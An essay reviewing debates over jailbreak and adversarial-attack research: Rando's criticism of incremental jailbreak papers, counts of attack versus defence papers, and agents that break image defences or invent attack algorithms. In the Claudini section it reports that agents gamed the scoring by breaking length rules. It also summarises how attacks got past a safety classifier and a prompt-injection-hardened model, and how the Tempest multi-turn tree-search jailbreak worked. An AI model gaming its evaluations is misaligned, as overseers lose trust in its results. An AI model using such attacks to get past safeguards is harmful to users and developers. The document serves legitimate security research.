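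Companies make some of their work on defences public. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that checks whether messages to or from another model are safe. Test results for commercial models are also public. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5, compared with 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Other researchers can use such figures to judge how well a defence works, but not to learn how to build one. So secrecy about methods remains a plausible explanation, though nobody has measured how much it contributes.

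### The case against another jailbreak paper

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), Rando compares jailbreak research to the ImageNet competition, in which research groups competed to classify images more accurately. He has worked on attacks himself, including the one on Glaze. He wants researchers to ask before starting a project whether they will find a new vulnerability or only a better way to exploit a known one.

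He thinks the early jailbreak papers passed this test. They showed that a model trained to refuse harmful requests may comply when the user rewords them. GCG then showed that an algorithm could find strings of text that work on several models, and other researchers used language models to write jailbreaks automatically. According to Rando, a typical later paper takes models already known to be vulnerable and raises the success rate by 5% with a variant of a known method. He points out that researchers testing a model's robustness still use the original GCG rather than its slightly improved successors.

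A gain of that size may not be real. Suppose two attacks are each tried on a separate sample of 100 requests, once per request, and one succeeds 60 times and the other 65. The standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the 5-point lead could easily be chance.

Rando's model for a healthier field is research on buffer overflows. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into an area of memory than fits, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which can let an attacker take control of the program. After the famous article *Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit* explained how to exploit this, academics did not write hundreds of papers about yet another overflow. The important later papers found fundamentally different ways to exploit the flaw or ways to defend against it. In a return-into-libc attack, for example, the attacker uses code already in memory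 instead of inserting new code. Defences included randomising where a program's parts are stored and adding stack canaries, which are values in memory that the program checks for changes to detect an overflow.

The comparison works well for academic papers, but people still had to report individual overflows so that developers could fix them. They could do that without writing a paper, much as Carlini reported website flaws and mostly didn't publish them. Someone who reports a new jailbreak may not get a reply from the developer, so a paper may be the only way to get the flaw noticed. If companies reliably answered these reports, people would have less reason to publish a paper about each jailbreak.

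Rando's criteria for a jailbreak paper at a main conference are:

- The target should be a model or defence that its designers claim is robust, and the requests should be ones that the developer's policy prohibits.
- The paper should not offer one more fictional scenario or encoding, or a small change that gets an old attack past a patch.
- Researchers should look for new kinds of threat in new systems, such as agents or models that accept images as well as text.

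The advice about patches is too strict in some cases. After KataGo's developer trained it to handle ring attacks, slightly different rings still beat it. This showed that KataGo had not learned to handle rings in general. A small variation of an attack is worth publishing if researchers have good reason to expect a fix to cover it.

According to Rando, some colleagues replied that researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work, so reviewers should help. Others defended incremental papers because they bring people into the field and build knowledge that might lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees with both points, but would prefer newcomers to work on problems where they could make more of a difference.

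Schneier similarly argued for training people by having them break ciphers. But newcomers can learn from a known attack without publishing it at a leading conference. For instance, Google has a self-study course in which students break simplified versions of published image defences.

Another reply was that language models are becoming more robust in practice. Rando accepts this, but attributes most of the improvement to companies surrounding their models with other components that outsiders can't inspect. These components protect users, but make it harder to tell whether anyone has solved the underlying problem.

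### More attacks, or better use of defences?

Zhang considers the objection that researchers must know how systems fail before they can defend them. On this view, a field that studies new systems should produce more attacks at first, since early defences might address the wrong threat. Attack research can also show that a threat is smaller than people thought, as one review did for attacks that recover private data from gradients.

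Zhang replies that researchers have studied adversarial examples, membership inference and model theft for years. If attack papers were ahead only because the field was young, the gap should have narrowed. In Zhang's data it opened around 2016 and was widest in 2021. (It narrows after 2022, but Zhang attributes this to reviews not yet citing recent papers.)

The argument about established topics is persuasive, but the widening gap between the numbers of attack and defence papers is weak support for it. Suppose researchers publish 60 attack papers and 50 defence papers one year, and 600 and 500 some years later. The gap has grown from 10 papers to 100, but the ratio hasn't changed. New kinds of system also create new threats to study. An agent that reads email and uses other programs can do damage that an image classifier can't, so researchers with long experience of image classifiers don't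 necessarily know how agents fail.

It's also hard to separate attack research from defence research. Adversarial training, the most successful defence for image classifiers, runs an attack at every step. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that most existing safeguards rely on assumptions about attackers' skills and resources, and that these assumptions become less reliable as AI agents improve. It concludes that defenders need agents that can attack. A paper presenting such an agent would probably count as attack research in Zhang's data, even if only defenders used the agent.

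Another objection is that plenty of defences exist but few are usable, and the search behind AutoAdvExBench supports this. Carlini and colleagues searched nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years. Preferring to include too many papers rather than miss some, they found just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, including 1,652 that might propose defences. From these they chose 211 different defences with public code, but after a few hours' work on each they could reproduce only 46 papers. Most of the others failed because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions.

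A company couldn't easily try the other 165 defences, even if they were good ideas, because they lack maintained code. Publishing another 165 in the same condition wouldn't solve that problem.

Even a defence that runs may be impractical. Zhang cites research on attackers who copy a neural network by taking physical measurements of the hardware it runs on. An academic can demonstrate such an attack with fairly accessible equipment, but stopping it may require redesigning the hardware. *APEX* (2026), a paper presenting a defence for AI agents, reports that a rival product let fewer attacks through under adaptive testing, but largely because it blocked more of the agent's legitimate work.

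Zhang accepts that deployment may be the main obstacle in some areas, but still sees a need for public defence research. If companies solve these problems privately, nobody else learns what worked. The most useful incentives might therefore be rewards for maintaining defences and testing them in real products, though Zhang leaves open which incentives would help.

### Agents that do attack research

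AutoAdvExBench tests whether AI agents can do the routine work of breaking image defences. The agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change each pixel. It must write a program that alters the images so that the defended classifier gets them wrong. Carlini's group counts a defence as broken if the attack cuts its accuracy by more than half. The benchmark has 24 simplified defences from the Google course and 51 implementations of published defences.

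In the version from March 2025, the best agent on research code, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51. The researchers recorded how far it got with each defence:

| Step | Defences that reached it |
|---|---|
| Get the classifier into a usable form | 31 |
| Obtain useful gradients | 22 |
| Run a one-step attack | 13 |
| Run an iterated attack | 11 |

In 29 of its 40 failures, the agent never obtained useful gradients, and in 20 of those it never got the classifier into a usable form. None of the tested models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow. So the agents often got stuck on the same messy code that stops people from using the defences. The cost per defence ranged from $0.51 to $3.74 depending on the model, so price was not the obstacle.

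In the version published that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that an agent using Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research implementations. Several agents combined broke 37% of them and 87% of the course exercises. These results are more than a year old, and current agents can probably do better.

Panfilov, Romov and colleagues went further in *Claudini* (2026) by having agents invent attack algorithms. They gave an agent 33 published methods for attacking language models, along with their results, and a program that scored new methods under a fixed limit on computation. The agent repeatedly wrote a new algorithm, tested it and used the results to plan the next one.

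One of the models attacked was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. The best published method made it label 19 of 40 weapons-related requests as safe, while the best new algorithm succeeded with 32. The researchers had full access to the model's internals, and getting past a filter is only one step towards getting a harmful answer from the model it protects. In another experiment, agents developed algorithms on three unrelated models using meaningless targets. Some of these algorithms then succeeded every time in a prompt-injection test on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks.

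How impressive that 100% is depends on the comparison. *Claudini* compares it with 82% for the best earlier method with automatically tuned settings. The conference abstract by Panfilov and colleagues gives only 56% for the best earlier method. They therefore want researchers who propose new attacks to tune older methods as thoroughly as their own.

The agents mostly combined published ideas and adjusted settings, and the researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm. They suspect the set-up limited the agents, which could test only complete attacks and couldn't explore half-formed ideas as a person would. But combining and tuning were enough to beat every published method the researchers tested, which supports Rando's view that small improvements to a known attack teach little.

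There is also some evidence that the incremental papers are useful. When an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and internet access, its best algorithm had a loss of 2.12 on the training task (lower is better). With all 33 methods, many of which were small improvements on GCG of the kind Rando criticises, it reached 0.12.

The agents also cheated. One kept searching for lucky random starting points and made its attack strings longer than the rules allowed. This improved its score in training but not on new requests. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes a model trained to attack other models, warns that an agent can similarly change parts of a test that a real attacker couldn't reach. People therefore still have to check that an automated attack follows its threat model.

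The AI company Intology says that its system Zochi has already produced a complete attack paper, *Tempest* (Zhou and Arel, 2025). *Tempest* presents a jailbreak that explores several conversations at once and builds on any partial compliance. According to Intology's *zochi publishes a paper*, people gave Zochi only a topic, "novel jailbreaking methods", and it chose the approach, ran the experiments and wrote the text. People made the figures, checked the code and results, corrected small errors and answered the reviewers. ACL, a leading conference on language processing, accepted the paper for its main programme, which took 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions (ACL, 2025).

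This is a company's account of its own product, and the paper names two people as its authors. If it is accurate, we may learn as much from it about jailbreak papers as about Zochi. Researchers had already published jailbreaks that used tree searches and others that took several turns of conversation. Tempest combined the two, and Intology's headline results were success rates of 100% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 97% on GPT-4, both old models by then. Rando would probably not have considered that enough for a main conference.

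### What would still count as a contribution

Panfilov and colleagues argue that every new defence should have to survive attacks by automated research agents before anyone takes its claims seriously. That would easily catch many weak defences, but surviving the test might prove little. The designers of APEX tried an automated attack tool on one benchmark and found that it hardly did better than the existing attacks, so they left it out of their reported results. If they had reported that their defence passed this test, readers could have credited the defence for a result that was due to the weak attack.

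If agents can raise the success rate of a known attack, people can contribute more by finding new kinds of weaknesses. Agents may help with this too. *ASPIRE* (2026) describes a system that looks for new weaknesses throughout an AI agent's workflow instead of pursuing a preset goal. *AutoPI* (2026) argues that automated attackers should find substantially different attacks. Fifty versions of the same trick may have a high success rate, but a defender learns about only one weakness from them.

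Explaining a failure is also more useful than demonstrating it again. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) argues that many tests show that an agent failed but not which condition made the failure possible, so the defender can only add general screening. Its method searches for that condition to show where a repair is needed.

Routine attacks would still be necessary, but they could appear as tests in defence papers, as they do for AttriGuard, rather than in separate papers. Conferences could require such a test with every defence and keep separate attack papers for new weaknesses, explanations and successful attacks on defences that had passed the test. A count like Zhang's would then include fewer attack papers, even if researchers were running more attacks than before.
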